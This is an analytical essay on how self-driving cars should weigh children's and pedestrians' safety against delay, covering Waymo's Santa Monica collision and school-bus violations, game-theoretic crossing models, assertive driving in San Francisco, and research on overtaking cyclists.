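In January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked hard, whereas Uber's software in Tempe never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Investigators' early accounts mention no fault in the sensors or brakes, so the remaining question is how fast the car should have been going before the child appeared.

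### The collision in Santa Monica

The crash happened at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, during the morning drop-off. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just let a passenger out in front of the elementary school and was empty. It turned left onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went towards its front and hurried across the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

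She came from the car's left, so she had almost cleared its path when it hit her. If the car had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her.

According to Waymo's blog post about the crash, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her. The company also claims that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has less than a fifth as much energy at 6 mph as at 14, so if the claim is right, the girl was much better off than she would have been with a human driver.

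### The attentive human driver

The 14 mph figure comes from what Waymo calls its peer-reviewed model. The company doesn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a simulated driver that Waymo uses as a benchmark. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, explain how the company applies NIEON.

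NIEON models a driver who is never drunk and never looks away from the danger, with response times and evasive manoeuvres based on data from human drivers. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists, since everyone's attention sometimes leaves the road. Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counts only the best outcome, whereas a person would have to choose without knowing the results. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the model's deceleration when braking increases at a constant rate up to a maximum. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, replacing the party who had to react with NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk.

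This makes NIEON a demanding benchmark. Waymo also requires its cars to match or beat NIEON in each group of scenarios, sorted by type of conflict and type of road user, so that good results with other cars can't hide bad results with pedestrians. But Waymo built the model, and applying it to a crash sometimes takes expert judgment. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted that the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

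Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only what happened after the girl came into view. Waymo uses NIEON to test how well a car responds to another road user's surprising action, and the simulated human presumably started at the same 17 mph as the car. If so, and if both braked at a constant 7 m/s², the human began braking only about 0.3 seconds later than the car. At a starting speed of 10 mph, the same simulated human would have stopped before reaching the girl, despite reacting later than the car.

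So the car may have done better than an attentive driver who approached at 17 mph and still worse than a slower driver with ordinary reflexes. Waymo's comparison doesn't establish which of the two a child outside a school is entitled to expect. It times the driver's response from the moment she ran out and treats that as a surprise, although a child running out near a school at 8:30 on a school morning is not very surprising.

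### Seventeen miles an hour or ten

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" given that it was close to an elementary school at drop-off time and young pedestrians were present. Its summary mentions other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, all visible signs that a child might step into the road.

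A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration:

*d = v² / 2a*

With *a* at 7 m/s², a firm stop on a dry road, the formula gives these distances:

| Speed (mph) | Braking distance (metres) | Time to travel 100 metres (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 22 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 15 |
| 17 | 4.1 | 13 |
| 25 | 8.9 | 9 |

These distances don't include how far the car travels before it starts braking, which also increases with speed. Slowing from 17 to 10 mph cuts the braking distance by almost two thirds.

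Waymo's own speeds allow a more direct estimate. A car that slows from 17 to 6 mph over some distance could have stopped completely in the same distance, with the same constant braking, from

*√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph*.

The car might therefore have avoided hitting the girl if it had been going one mile an hour slower. The speed limit where she was crossing was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before that point. At 15 mph the car would have stopped roughly 40 centimetres short of her, which is too small a margin to rely on. At 10 mph it would have stopped about two metres short.

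The slower speed delays passengers and the drivers behind by about nine seconds per 100 metres. The car in Santa Monica had no passenger, so slowing down would have delayed following traffic and perhaps the next customer. It would also have affected Waymo, which sells fewer rides if each takes longer. At the federal values for time and life that Goodall reports, delaying six people by nine seconds is worth it if it lowers the chance of a death by more than one in 46 million, even without counting nonfatal injuries.

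Deciding where a car should slow to 10 mph is difficult, because a child could be standing behind any parked van in the city. A car that passed every parked van at 10 mph would take two and a half times as long as one driving at 25. Passengers would stop using it, and drivers behind might overtake dangerously. The case for 10 mph depends on evidence that a hidden child is likely, and there was plenty on 24th Street. Based on these numbers, 17 mph looks too fast for that place and hour, though it was well under the limit.

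Cars hidden behind other cars raise a similar problem. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021), which presents a method for testing how planners cope with blocked views, simulated 80 such collisions, nearly all involving left turns across oncoming traffic. On average, the two vehicles could see each other for 1.65 seconds before impact. Human drivers take 1.3 to 1.5 seconds on average to respond, which leaves almost no time to brake. The paper concludes that drivers have to anticipate such situations. An ADS reacts faster, but it too can brake only for what it has detected, so a child hidden from view is protected mainly by the car already driving slowly.

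NHTSA is asking Waymo how that speed is set. Among other things, it wants to know how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how often its cars drive through them, and how the cars detect children and groups of children. The investigation also covers streets next to school zones, which matters here because the legal limit rose by 10 mph within a few metres, even though the children on both sides of the zone boundary were the same.

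### A rule with no trade-off

School buses should be an easier case. Texas law, for instance, requires drivers approaching a stopped school bus with its stop signals on to stop and stay stopped. This gives the children strict priority over everyone they delay, so nobody has to decide how to weigh their safety against the delay or estimate the probability that a child is there.

In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly broke the rule against passing a stopped school bus. On 22 September, one came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a bus that was letting students off. According to NHTSA (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students, and down its other side past the extended stop arm. The agency opened an investigation in October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that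 similar incidents had already happened.

The school district in Austin, Texas, soon listed 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to the district's letter, one car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets when children were travelling, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district wanted the pause to last until Waymo could ensure that the cars would obey the law. The burden would have fallen only on Waymo and its passengers, who would have lost the service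 for more than eight hours a day. In late November NHTSA asked the company whether it had complied or planned to. In January one of its cars passed another Austin school bus at 7:55 a.m., during the hours the district had asked it to avoid.

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files with NHTSA when it recalls a product. The company had designed its cars not to obstruct certain "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and moved on to let it through.

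The software had therefore wrongly put making room for the bus ahead of protecting the children it was carrying. A school bus with its lights flashing may need room to pass, but the lights also warn that children are crossing. The fix reversed the order, so that staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on took priority over keeping out of another vehicle's way.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it finished installing the fix on 17 November. Its cars stayed on the road in the meantime, and the last of the 12 citations it links to the fault dates from 14 November. In December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

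The August release may not explain every incident. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September, but Atlanta schools counted six incidents from May to November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If any of the six happened before the release, they had another cause.

No car hit anyone in these incidents. Waymo pointed out in the recall report that the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past. This reduces the danger, but a bus can hide a child at least as well as a Chevrolet Suburban. Six weeks after Waymo filed the report, its car in Santa Monica detected a child as soon as she began to emerge but could not stop in time. The law prevents this risk by requiring everyone to wait, whether or not a child is in view.

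### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, almost two months after Waymo had finished installing the fix, an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin initially stopped for a school bus, as the law required. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video. The bus, facing the opposite direction, had stopped to pick up students, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car.

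The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance service, where people advise the cars. While the car waited, a fourth driver went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the driver behind it followed.

Reordering the software's priorities could not have prevented this. The software was set to wait for a school bus with its signals on, but it relied on an assistant's mistaken answer that this was not one. The law gives children absolute priority over traffic, but here that priority depended on one worker reading the scene correctly. The NTSB has not said why the assistant made the mistake.

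Waymo could have set up the question differently, because a wrong "yes" only makes the car wait, while a wrong "no" sends it past children who may be about to cross. It could have required a second person to confirm a "no", or kept the car stopped as long as its own sensors suggested flashing lights. Either change would cause more needless delays but fewer illegal passes. Strict priority for children would seem to justify the extra delays. Even then, somebody has to decide how sure a car must be before it treats a bus as having no active signals, so the rule still requires a judgment about risk, which it was meant to avoid.

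### Better than human drivers, and whether the fix worked

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street had human drivers. Officials cited in School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, said Austin's schools recorded thousands of such violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November update had brought the cars "to a level better than human drivers in this important area".

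He may be right, but the totals can't show it, because human drivers pass far more buses than Waymo's cars do. A fair comparison would measure how often Waymo's cars and human drivers commit a violation when they encounter a stopped bus. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the company did not include them in its report.

The wider record supports Waymo more strongly. Waymo claims 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI back its claim to be safer overall. That is a large benefit to pedestrians and a good reason not to ban the cars over a few dozen incidents in which nobody was hurt. But it doesn't settle what the cars should do at a stopped school bus. Human drivers pass them illegally thousands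 of times a year in one city, but the law has never excused a driver because others do it more often. Since Waymo can correct every car in its fleet with one update, it can reasonably be held to a higher standard than the average human driver.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The agency gave no count. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

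Neither statement is conclusive. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the fix was several times as long, so most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even if they had become less frequent. Schools and police were also watching for violations by then. Citations are an incomplete measure because many schools close for the summer and a car can pass a bus illegally without being ticketed. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. It would also have to separate the incidents by cause, because preventing a mistake like the one in Novi requires changing how the remote assistants work, and a software update that reorders the car's priorities does not do that.

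## Pedestrians crossing in front of a car that always gives way

Pedestrians keep arriving all day in a city centre. If they learn that self-driving cars stop for anyone who steps into the road, they can hold the cars up for as long as they like. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of an academic article that appeared in print in 2018, Millard-Ball (2016) predicted that pedestrians would do this and that dense city centres could end up gridlocked. His analysis uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

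### The crossing game

A pedestrian at the kerb can cross or wait, and an approaching driver can stop or keep going. Each would like to go first, but a collision is the worst outcome for both. In the invented numbers below, crossing at once is worth 1 to the pedestrian and a collision is worth −1,000. For the driver, stopping is worth −1 because he loses time, and a collision is worth −100 because of damage, legal trouble and guilt.

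| | Driver stops | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian 1, driver −1 | Pedestrian −999, driver −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 0, driver −1 | Pedestrian 0, driver 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. If the pedestrian crosses, the driver does best to stop, and if the driver stops, the pedestrian does best to cross, so that pair is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for the driver to keep going and the pedestrian to wait, because each choice is the best response to the other. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium occurs.

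Local custom often determines who yields, according to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*. Where pedestrians usually wait, crossing is riskier, which gives pedestrians another reason to wait. Millard-Ball writes that on most streets pedestrians yield even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted.

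If the car always stops, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies. The pedestrian gets 1 for crossing and 0 for waiting, so she crosses, and the passenger's preferred outcome is no longer possible. Millard-Ball notes that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, which a law-abiding car can't do. Pedestrians give way to human drivers partly because a driver might not be paying attention.

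### When stepping out pays

Let *B* be the pedestrian's benefit from crossing now, *H* the harm of a collision and *p* the probability that the car doesn't stop. She gains on average by crossing when

*B > p × H*, or equivalently *p < B / H*.

If a pedestrian counts the benefit of crossing as 1 and the harm of being hit as 1,000, she crosses only when the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 1,000. If one human driver in 200 fails to stop, her expected harm is 5, so she waits. If a self-driving car fails to stop only once in 100,000 times, her expected harm is 0.01, and she would cross even if it saved her hardly any time.

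The threshold varies with the person and the street. Someone about to miss a train might value crossing at 10 and accept a risk of one in 100. A slower car does less harm, and if the harm from a collision were only 20, a pedestrian who values crossing at 1 would cross at any risk below one in 20. Slowing down near pedestrians therefore protects them but also encourages them to step out.

A car that always tries to stop for pedestrians will sometimes be unable to. Millard-Ball's argument holds only when the car can see the pedestrian and has room to brake. At 25 mph a firm stop takes about nine metres, so a person who steps out five metres ahead is in danger no matter how the developers rank her interests.

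While human drivers make up much of the traffic, their presence also deters pedestrians from exploiting self-driving cars. At the failure rates above, a pedestrian who can't tell the two kinds of car apart should wait rather than step out unless human drivers make up less than about a fifth of traffic. She can often recognise a self-driving car by the sensors on its roof. But on a road with several lanes, a self-driving car that stops for her can't protect her from a human driver in the next lane, such as those who passed the school bus in Austin while a Waymo was stopped beside them.

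Real pedestrians also don't calculate like this. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium*, a 2023 comparison of four game-theoretic models, reports that people depart from the kind of equilibrium described above. The formula is therefore better at predicting the direction of a change in behaviour than its size.

There is little direct evidence that people exploit these cars. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) cites a questionnaire, a video analysis and Millard-Ball's model as showing that pedestrians may take advantage once they understand that a car always yields. But the model predicts this behavior, so it can't also serve as evidence for it. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, Millard-Ball hadn't tried it himself because he always noticed self-driving cars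 a bit too late to step in front of one.

For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford University hid a driver in a car-seat costume so that the car seemed to have no driver, then observed how 67 people reacted to it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The encounters went smoothly except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as someone was about to cross. This is evidence against the idea that people rush in front of any car that looks empty, but Millard-Ball's prediction is about what they do after months of watching such cars stop.

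### Putting a number on the conflict

The crossing game treats the pedestrian and the car as opponents. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a way to measure how opposed they are. Their score starts from the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group, human or machine, hold incompatible goals. It covers several topics, each weighted by how much the two members care about it:

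*score = average over topics of (chance of picking that pair × conflict between their goals × √(w₁ × w₂))*

Conflict ranges from 0 for compatible goals to 1 for mutually exclusive goals, and *w₁* and *w₂* are the two members' weights for the topic.

Kierans and colleagues apply this to a scenario from the driving simulator CARLA in which a pedestrian appears unexpectedly in front of an autonomous vehicle. They list eight events to avoid, including collisions, traffic violations and a blocked route. Hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 0.50 for the vehicle and 0.99 for the pedestrian. A blocked route has a weight of 0.30 for the vehicle and 0.05 for the pedestrian.

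They then simulate 1,000 pedestrians and vehicles. With equal numbers of each and complete conflict on every topic, their weights imply a score of about 0.11, compared with a maximum of about 0.5. The score for pedestrian collisions alone would be about 0.35. Most of the difference comes from averaging in seven topics that the pedestrian is assumed to care little about, so the choice of topics largely determines the result.

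None of these inputs comes from observing or asking pedestrians. Kierans and colleagues derived the vehicle's weights from the penalties in a CARLA driving challenge and estimated the pedestrian's weights themselves. They also assumed that the two parties, though both trying to avoid all eight events, may disagree about how, and simulated different degrees of disagreement.

The score is also a poor fit for the crossing game. A pedestrian who repeatedly stops a car may not care that she is blocking its route, and her low weight pulls the score down even though the passenger is stuck. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out power differences and changes over time. Both matter here because the dispute is about who can force whom to wait, and it gets worse as pedestrians learn that the car always gives way.

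### Who gains from each response

Millard-Ball suggests that cities could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off the road and punishing jaywalkers. Passengers and the companies that carry them would benefit, while pedestrians, many of whom never use the cars, would face detours and fines. Scientific American adds that liability for collisions would fall mainly on pedestrians, because they would be breaking the law, and less on manufacturers. Uber's software in Tempe was built on the assumption that people cross only at crosswalks, and fences would make that assumption true.

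Some places, however, have relaxed the jaywalking laws that enforcement depends on. Since 2023, police in California have been able to stop someone for jaywalking only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. Since 2025, New York City has let people cross outside crosswalks and against the signal, though people crossing outside a crosswalk must still yield to traffic that has the right of way.

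Under California's test, the more reliably a self-driving car gives way, the smaller the danger of a collision and the harder it is for police to justify stopping a person who walks in front of it. In New York, the car keeps its legal priority between crosswalks, but that is of little use to a passenger if the car gives way to everybody.

A city could instead accept slower cars. Millard-Ball proposes more streets designed for walking, with passengers dropped off at the edge of commercial districts. Huseyin (2016) reports in *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study* that Millard-Ball also favours shared spaces such as the Dutch *woonerf*, a residential street without a strict division between road and pavement. Pedestrians gain most, along with children who could play outside. People who can't walk far lose out unless the city lets some vehicles through. Millard-Ball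 writes in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* that, for a passenger, the trip would be like driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

If the trips become too slow, people may go back to driving themselves. Scientific American describes this as one of Millard-Ball's three scenarios, alongside pedestrian supremacy and stricter regulation. Everyone near the road would lose some of the safety that self-driving cars were supposed to bring. This is probably the worst of the three scenarios, because drivers would save time by being dangerous enough that pedestrians fear them.

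A company could also respond in its own software, by having the car sometimes refuse to yield.

### Threatening pedestrians

The game in the table has a third equilibrium, in which both players choose partly at random. The driver keeps going once in 1,000 encounters, just often enough that the pedestrian gains nothing on average by crossing. She crosses once in 100 encounters, just often enough that he gains nothing on average by keeping going.

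In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) extended this idea to a series of decisions, which they call Sequential Chicken. The car and the pedestrian approach the same point across a row of squares, and each moves one or two squares per turn. Whoever slows down loses time, but if neither does, they collide. The researchers find the best strategy by working backwards from the collision. When the two are equally close, each should become more likely to yield as the distance shrinks, without ever being certain to. Once only one of them yields, the other goes first.

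Camara and Fox recommend such strategies to solve what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, in which a machine that yields to everyone makes no progress. They accept that the car will occasionally hit someone, and the small probability of being hit is the "credible threat" that makes other pedestrians consider waiting.

One argument for letting a self-driving car pose some threat to pedestrians who cross in front of it is that human drivers already do, and the car's threat could be much smaller. Passengers also have a legitimate interest in arriving, and a car that blocks the street delays buses and may tempt drivers to overtake it dangerously. If the threat deters nearly everyone, the car almost never has to carry it out.

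But small children, drunk people and those who can't see the car will step out despite the threat, which then becomes a plan to hit a few of them so that others wait. Suppose the car doesn't give way to one in 1,000 of the pedestrians who step out, each collision is fatal, and each pedestrian who waits spares six people a five-second delay. Using the federal values for time and life that Goodall reports, the delay avoided is worth about 11 cents in total, and the time saved outweighs the deaths only if fewer than one pedestrian in about 85,000 steps out regardless. This estimate leaves out the time that pedestrians lose by waiting, which would further weaken the case for the threat.

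Another problem with the model is that the car gets through more often when a collision would hurt the pedestrian more than the car. A company that followed this strategy would be exploiting pedestrians' vulnerability, and a heavier vehicle could take priority more often. Human drivers already benefit from this, but mostly because they are careless or in a hurry. A developer would have to write the decision not to stop into the software, knowing that it would eventually kill somebody. It's hard to see how saving a few seconds could justify that.

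### Creeping forward

A car can be assertive without threatening to injure anyone. It can edge forward at walking pace or less, which signals that it is about to go and lets it occupy the space first, while still stopping for anyone who steps in front. At 2 mph, braking at 7 m/s² takes about 6 centimetres, and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds would bring the total to about a quarter of a metre.

Camara and Fox suggest that the threat that makes a pedestrian wait could be "some smaller negative utility" than a collision, such as the discomfort of having a vehicle enter one's personal space. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle. The vehicle was limited to 0.2 metres per second, less than half a mile an hour, and carried a person who could cut the power at any moment.

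The researchers asked 27 volunteers to cross in front of the vehicle 20 times each. The volunteers had to place one foot on each tile, which slowed them to roughly the same degree as the car. Whenever the two were on course to meet, the vehicle's software used the game's strategy to choose between full and half speed. Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 involved such a conflict. Pedestrians went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%.

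The model fitted the behaviour best when a collision counted as only as bad for a pedestrian as a three-second delay. Soni and Fox would expect the equivalent for a real crash to be millions of seconds. They suggest that the volunteers trusted the person on board to stop the vehicle, or wanted to avoid near misses as well as contact. In three crossings the person on board had to make an emergency stop, and the volunteers involved said they had been testing whether this would happen.

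The result gives some support to creeping, because people often gave way to a vehicle that was unlikely to hurt them. The 57% is a weaker guide to who would win on a street, because after each crossing the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if she had lost, which tends to even out the results. The study also had no comparison with a car that always yields, so it doesn't measure how much time creeping saves.

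Creeping forward would delay the people who are easiest to intimidate. A confident commuter will walk in front of the car, expecting it to stop, while an elderly man with a stick may wait at the kerb until the road is empty. At a marked crosswalk, the car would also be pressing people to give up their right of way, and *Ghost Driver* suggests that pedestrians are most unsettled when a car moves into the crosswalk.

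Creeping forward is easier to defend where pedestrians don't have priority and a steady stream of them has already kept the car waiting. Even then, a traffic light would often be fairer, because it makes timid and bold people wait equally and a public authority sets the timing.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

In San Francisco, Waymo has already made its cars less deferential. *It's Not Your Imagination*, a June 2025 article on the local news site SFist, relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. Human drivers often do the same, although it is technically against the rules.

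Six months later, Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company had done this deliberately. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that it had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in such a busy city, and that overly passive cars become disruptive.

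Marc Schreiber, one of the people Bindley interviewed, was in a crosswalk when a Waymo car began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. It startled him, and he guessed that the company had reprogrammed the cars. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown because the cars weren't agile enough, but now she has no problem doing so. The company policy that shortened her trips also affected Schreiber, who learned of it only by walking in front of a car.

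In both crosswalk reports, the car stopped and let the pedestrian pass, then left sooner than the rules allow. This is much milder than the threat in Sequential Chicken. The remaining danger is to a child a few steps behind a parent, or to someone who turns back for a dropped phone. Its severity depends mainly on how quickly the car accelerates while people are still in the crosswalk.

The change hasn't made the cars bold in every situation. A reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) still complained of cars freezing or overreacting to minor obstacles and causing traffic jams. A company's cars can evidently be too timid in one situation and too pushy in another.

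The available crash figures also don't show whether pedestrians have lost out. The 92% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes that Waymo claims dates from May 2025, so it mostly reflects how the cars drove before these reports. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) describes a later comparison in which Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. These figures don't establish that assertive driving explains the smaller reduction in San Francisco, because they aren't specific to pedestrians, and Streetsblog SF warns that differences in which crashes count as reportable to the police may explain it.

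A crash rate would not capture most of the change. If a woman waits at a marked crosswalk while three Waymo cars go by, or jumps back because one starts moving, no crash record includes her. A better measure would be how often the cars stop for people waiting to cross, and how long those people wait, before and after each software update. Waymo's cars already have to detect people at the kerb, so the company could easily count them and publish the results.

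## Overtaking a cyclist: weighing three parties or ranking the rules

A pedestrian who steps out usually delays a car for seconds, but a slow cyclist on a narrow road can delay it for minutes, and the car may have to break a traffic rule to get past. Two papers from July 2025, by the same five researchers at Delft University of Technology, analyze such a case. The researchers adapted it from a real incident in which a Tesla's driving software stayed behind a cyclist where double solid lines forbade overtaking, and a human driver overtook anyway.

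In the simulated version, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a two-lane road seven metres wide, with a speed limit of 30 km/h and no oncoming traffic. A car that stays behind her takes 12 minutes to travel a kilometre, instead of two at the speed limit.

### Turning a reason into a score

Three parties have a stake in what the car does. The policymaker wants it to obey the lane rule, the driver (the person inside the automated car) wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to feel safe and comfortable. A formula gives each of them a satisfaction score between 0 and 1. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, the earlier of the two papers, uses these settings:

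| Party | Score is 1 while the car | Score falls by 18% for |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | keeps to its side of the centre line | each metre over the line |
| Driver | has spent under 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, or is further away | each further second |
| Cyclist | stays more than 8 metres away | each metre closer, and each second beyond five spent that close |

The distances and times draw on studies of cyclists and drivers. The 18% comes from a constant, set at 0.2 in every formula, that the researchers describe as adjustable. The constant matters because it determines how one party's losses compare with another's before anyone assigns weights. One metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score by the same proportion as one more second of waiting lowers the driver's, and the researchers give no reason to think the two are equivalent.

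When any of the scores drops below 0.7, the planner looks for a new path and can temporarily reduce the penalty for entering a forbidden part of the road. In the simulation, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car then broke the lane rule, crossing into the oncoming lane to pass the cyclist, and reached its goal in 18 seconds, compared with 35 for a car that stayed behind.

The same alarm is of little use to the cyclist, because a careful overtake would set it off as well as a dangerous one. By the formula, her score is below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres, and any car passing her on a seven-metre road must come closer than that.

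### A third of the weight each

The second paper adds a way to choose the new path. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, average each party's score over the whole path and then combine the averages:

*score = B × (w₁ × policymaker + w₂ × driver + w₃ × cyclist)*

The weights add up to 1, and each starts at one third. *B* is a balance factor that equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any party has no weight. It is meant to discourage designers from ignoring any party. But it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number. If a designer gives the cyclist a weight of 0.01, the factor lowers every path's score but doesn't change which path wins.

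The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Under equal weights, overtaking with a small gap ranks first and staying behind ranks last.

Staying behind does badly because it displeases both the driver, who loses time, and the cyclist, who has a car close behind her. It's more surprising that the smallest gap wins, but the formulas make this likely if both papers use the same thresholds. Suppose the car moves out from one metre over the line to two, so that it passes the cyclist at two metres instead of one. While it is alongside, her score rises from 0.25 to 0.30, but the policymaker's falls from 0.82 to 0.67, nearly three times as much. Averaging over the whole path gives her discomfort during the pass even less weight. If a frightening pass lasts one second of a 20-second path and she is content for the rest, her average is still 0.96.

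The formulas also have a loophole. They base the driver's impatience on how long the car has been close to the cyclist, not on how late the driver is. A car that follows the cyclist from 13 metres back, even for an hour, therefore gets a perfect score for all three parties and would beat all four candidate paths.

Suryana and colleagues then varied the weights. The small gap ranks first when the driver counts most, the large gap when the cyclist does, and staying behind when the policymaker does. They describe no weights under which the medium gap, the obvious compromise, ranks first on its own. They also found that a small change in the weights can switch the car abruptly from one path to another, so two manufacturers who almost agree about how much a cyclist matters could sell cars that treat cyclists quite differently.

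### Is the policymaker a party or a referee?

The researchers chose the weights themselves. They list equal weighting as a limitation and don't claim to know which weights would be right. Whether giving each party a third is neutral depends on who counts as a party. If a passenger who also wanted to save time were added as a fourth, equally weighted party, the wish for speed would have half the weight instead of a third.

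Unlike the other two parties, the policymaker isn't on the road and loses nothing when the car crosses the line. Her rule protects other people, including those the car can't see yet, such as a driver coming over a hill. That driver has no score of her own. If the policymaker is one party among three, the scores of two people who gain from breaking the rule can outweigh hers, and the oncoming driver bears the risk.

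If the policymaker is a referee, she first decides which paths are allowed, and the other parties' wishes matter only in choosing among those paths. Suryana and colleagues come close to this view when they note that police may see compliance as yes or no. They also suggest that regulators could use the scores when approving a car, which would make the policymaker both the judge and one of the parties whose wishes are weighed.

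The referee's role fits traffic law better, because drivers can't normally justify an illegal manoeuvre by saying it saved time. But if the law allows no exceptions, the car has to stay at walking pace for as long as the cyclist is ahead, even when the road is otherwise empty. Exceptions are best written into the rule itself, because everyone on the road can then know about them, whereas only the developer knows about a weight inside a planner. For example, a legislature could allow drivers to cross the line to pass a very slow cyclist when the view ahead is clear.

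### Putting the rules in order

Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, developed a method that ranks rules instead of trading them off against one another. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rulebook as a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule has a measure of how badly a path breaks it, such as how long the car exceeds the speed limit. One path is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher-ranked one. When every rule has its own rank, lower-ranked rules matter only when paths tie on all the higher-ranked ones.

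The order may leave two rules unranked relative to each other. Some paths are then neither better nor worse than others, and developers are free to choose. Censi and colleagues think national regulations based on public debate should ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules, and developers should fill in the rest.

One of their examples resembles overtaking a cyclist. A car meets an obstacle and can get stuck behind it, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Getting stuck breaks the top rule, so the car squeezes past if lane keeping outranks clearance and crosses the boundary if the ranking is reversed.

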